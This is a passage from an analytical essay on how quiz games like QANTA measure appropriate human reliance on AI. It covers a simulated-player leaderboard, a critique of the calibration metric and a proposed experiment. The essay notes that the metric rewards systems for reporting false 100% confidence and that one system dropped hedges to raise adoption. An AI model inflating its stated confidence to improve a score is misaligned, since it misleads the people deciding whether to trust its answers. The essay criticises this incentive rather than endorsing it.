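Gor and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to medical diagnosis or legal review, and there are good reasons to take the warning seriously. A quiz player learns within a minute whether an answer was right, but a lawyer who accepts a made-up citation from an AI may not find out for weeks, if ever, and the client can lose the case as a result. Many legal questions also have no agreed answer to score a choice against. The Maryland sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short for players to become complacent.

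Gor and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which physicians gave up correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion. The quiz teams made this kind of error only 11 times. The tasks and people differ in so many ways that the comparison proves little, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate in a quiz to carry over to a clinic.

A game could still be useful if players' ranking carried over to their work but their error rates didn't. If the people who accept too many wrong answers in a quiz also do so at work, an employer could use the game to decide who needs training. Nobody seems to have tested this. Each person in Riedl and Weidmann's study worked in just one subject, so the results can't show whether somebody who works well with an AI on physics also does so on a moral question, let alone on a contract at work.

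### A leaderboard with a simulated player

On QANTA's 2026 leaderboard, the organisers also measure how AI systems affect a teammate, with GPT-4o-mini in place of the human player. "Effect" is the change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, and "adoption" is how often it uses a system's answer instead of its own.

Testing an AI with a simulated player takes few resources, can be repeated, and gives builders quick feedback. In 2025, QANTA told builders that it would use leaderboard scores from these tests to narrow down the systems for the live competition, though matches with people would decide the final ranking. An AI that helped people but not the simulated player might therefore have been eliminated before any match with people.

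Here are five of the systems on the leaderboard:

| Parts right | Adoption | Effect (points) | Calibration shown | Calibration if it always reported 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 34.2% | +15.8 | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| 89.1% | 33.8% | +16.4 | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| 53.6% | 47.8% | −14.0 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| 29.8% | 52.4% | −26.0 | 33.1% | 29.8% |
| 9.1% | 49.8% | −29.3 | 13.7% | 9.1% |

The simulated player adopted answers from bad systems more often than from good ones. It took about half the answers of a system that was right 9% of the time, and the player's accuracy fell by 29 points. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini already agreed with the good systems on many questions, so it had fewer of their answers to adopt. Counting only adoptions that follow a disagreement, as Guo and colleagues do, would remove this effect. But the large fall in accuracy shows that the simulated player also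 adopted wrong answers too readily. Human players would soon stop adopting answers from an AI they had seen get nine out of ten questions wrong.

Adoption alone therefore doesn't show how valuable a system is, and trying to raise it may do harm. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* describes a 2026 system that its builders explicitly optimised for adoption. They noticed that long explanations and hedged answers made users less willing to accept the system's suggestions, so they made it give short answers with brief reasons. Shorter explanations may well help a team with five seconds to decide, but a hedge can be a useful warning, and removing it could make people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

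The system's adoption rate of 33.8% does not show which of these happened, because the paper does not give separate rates for right and wrong answers. The positive effect of 16.4 points is better evidence that it helped, but only for GPT-4o-mini.

### Why the calibration figure rewards overconfidence

The calibration figure on QANTA's leaderboard comes from the average gap, described earlier, between a system's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It seems to be one minus this gap, because a system that got nothing right has a calibration of 100%, the score it would get by always reporting zero confidence.

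Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and c the confidence that the system reports. The average gap is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

This is a straight line in c, so the smallest gap is always at one end. If p is above one half, the system does best by reporting 100%, and if p is below one half, by reporting 0%. With p = 0.7, the average gap is 0.7 − 0.4c:

| Reported confidence | Average gap | Calibration shown | Average squared gap |
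|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 58% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 66% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.30 |

Each step towards false certainty improves the figure, but the squared gap in the last column is smallest for the honest report, whatever the value of p.

A system that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration equal to its accuracy. All five leading bonus systems have a calibration below their accuracy, so each could have improved its calibration by always reporting 100% confidence. The paper on the 2026 system calls the system's 88.2% calibration "strong", but always reporting 100% confidence would have raised it to 89.1%.

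The incentive is weaker than it might be because the overall leaderboard score is the sum of only the tossup score and the bonus effect, and under QANTA's 2026 rules a system's confidence is optional and does not count towards its score. Still, builders who trusted the calibration figure would make their systems' confidence less useful to people deciding whether to believe those systems.

### A test of the measure

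Testing whether a game measures appropriate reliance would require a purpose-built experiment. In the design below, people play individually, because team discussion makes it unclear who decided what. Each person answers 180 questions in six blocks of 30, answering each question once before seeing an AI's answer and once after.

The AI answers 50%, 70% or 90% of the questions in each block correctly, with two blocks at each accuracy level in random order. Each block's AI has a new nickname, and players learn after every question whether they were right. Players who rely on the AI appropriately should accept more of its answers as a 90% block goes on and fewer as a 50% block goes on. The AI's answers should come from real models, with the mix of right and wrong answers adjusted to reach each accuracy level.

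On half the questions, chosen at random, players earn points for their first answer, and on the rest they earn points for their final answer. They learn which answer counts only after giving both, so they have a reason to take both seriously.

On 30 of the 180 questions, also chosen at random, the player gets the same extra time to reconsider but no AI answer. If players correct 3% of their wrong answers on these questions, the researcher should not credit the AI with correcting a similar share of wrong answers on the others.

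On the other 150 questions, where the player sees the AI's answers, a player who is right 45% of the time alone would have about 78 disagreements with the AI in which one side is right. The researcher can use these disagreements to estimate a reliance level for each accuracy, as well as reliance and discrimination losses. Before giving a final answer, the player should also estimate the chance that each answer is right, so that the researcher can judge the choice by the player's beliefs as well as by the result.

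In a retest, the same people return a month later for new questions and new AIs. If people's discrimination loss in the first session does not predict their loss in the second, it is not a stable trait and the researcher should not use it to rank anyone.

The same people then do a task from their job with an AI's help, in the same two stages. For example, paralegals could check whether past rulings support a set of claims, using claims for which senior lawyers have already agreed on the answers. Some participants should see the AI's answer straight away, as they would at work, because answering first may change how they rely on the AI.

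Noise in the scores will make the link between game and work look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.5 and each score has a retest correlation of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.3, and a researcher will need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers should also compare the game score with a simpler predictor, how well people do the work task without AI, because an employer has no reason to run the game if that predicts people's reliance errors just as well.
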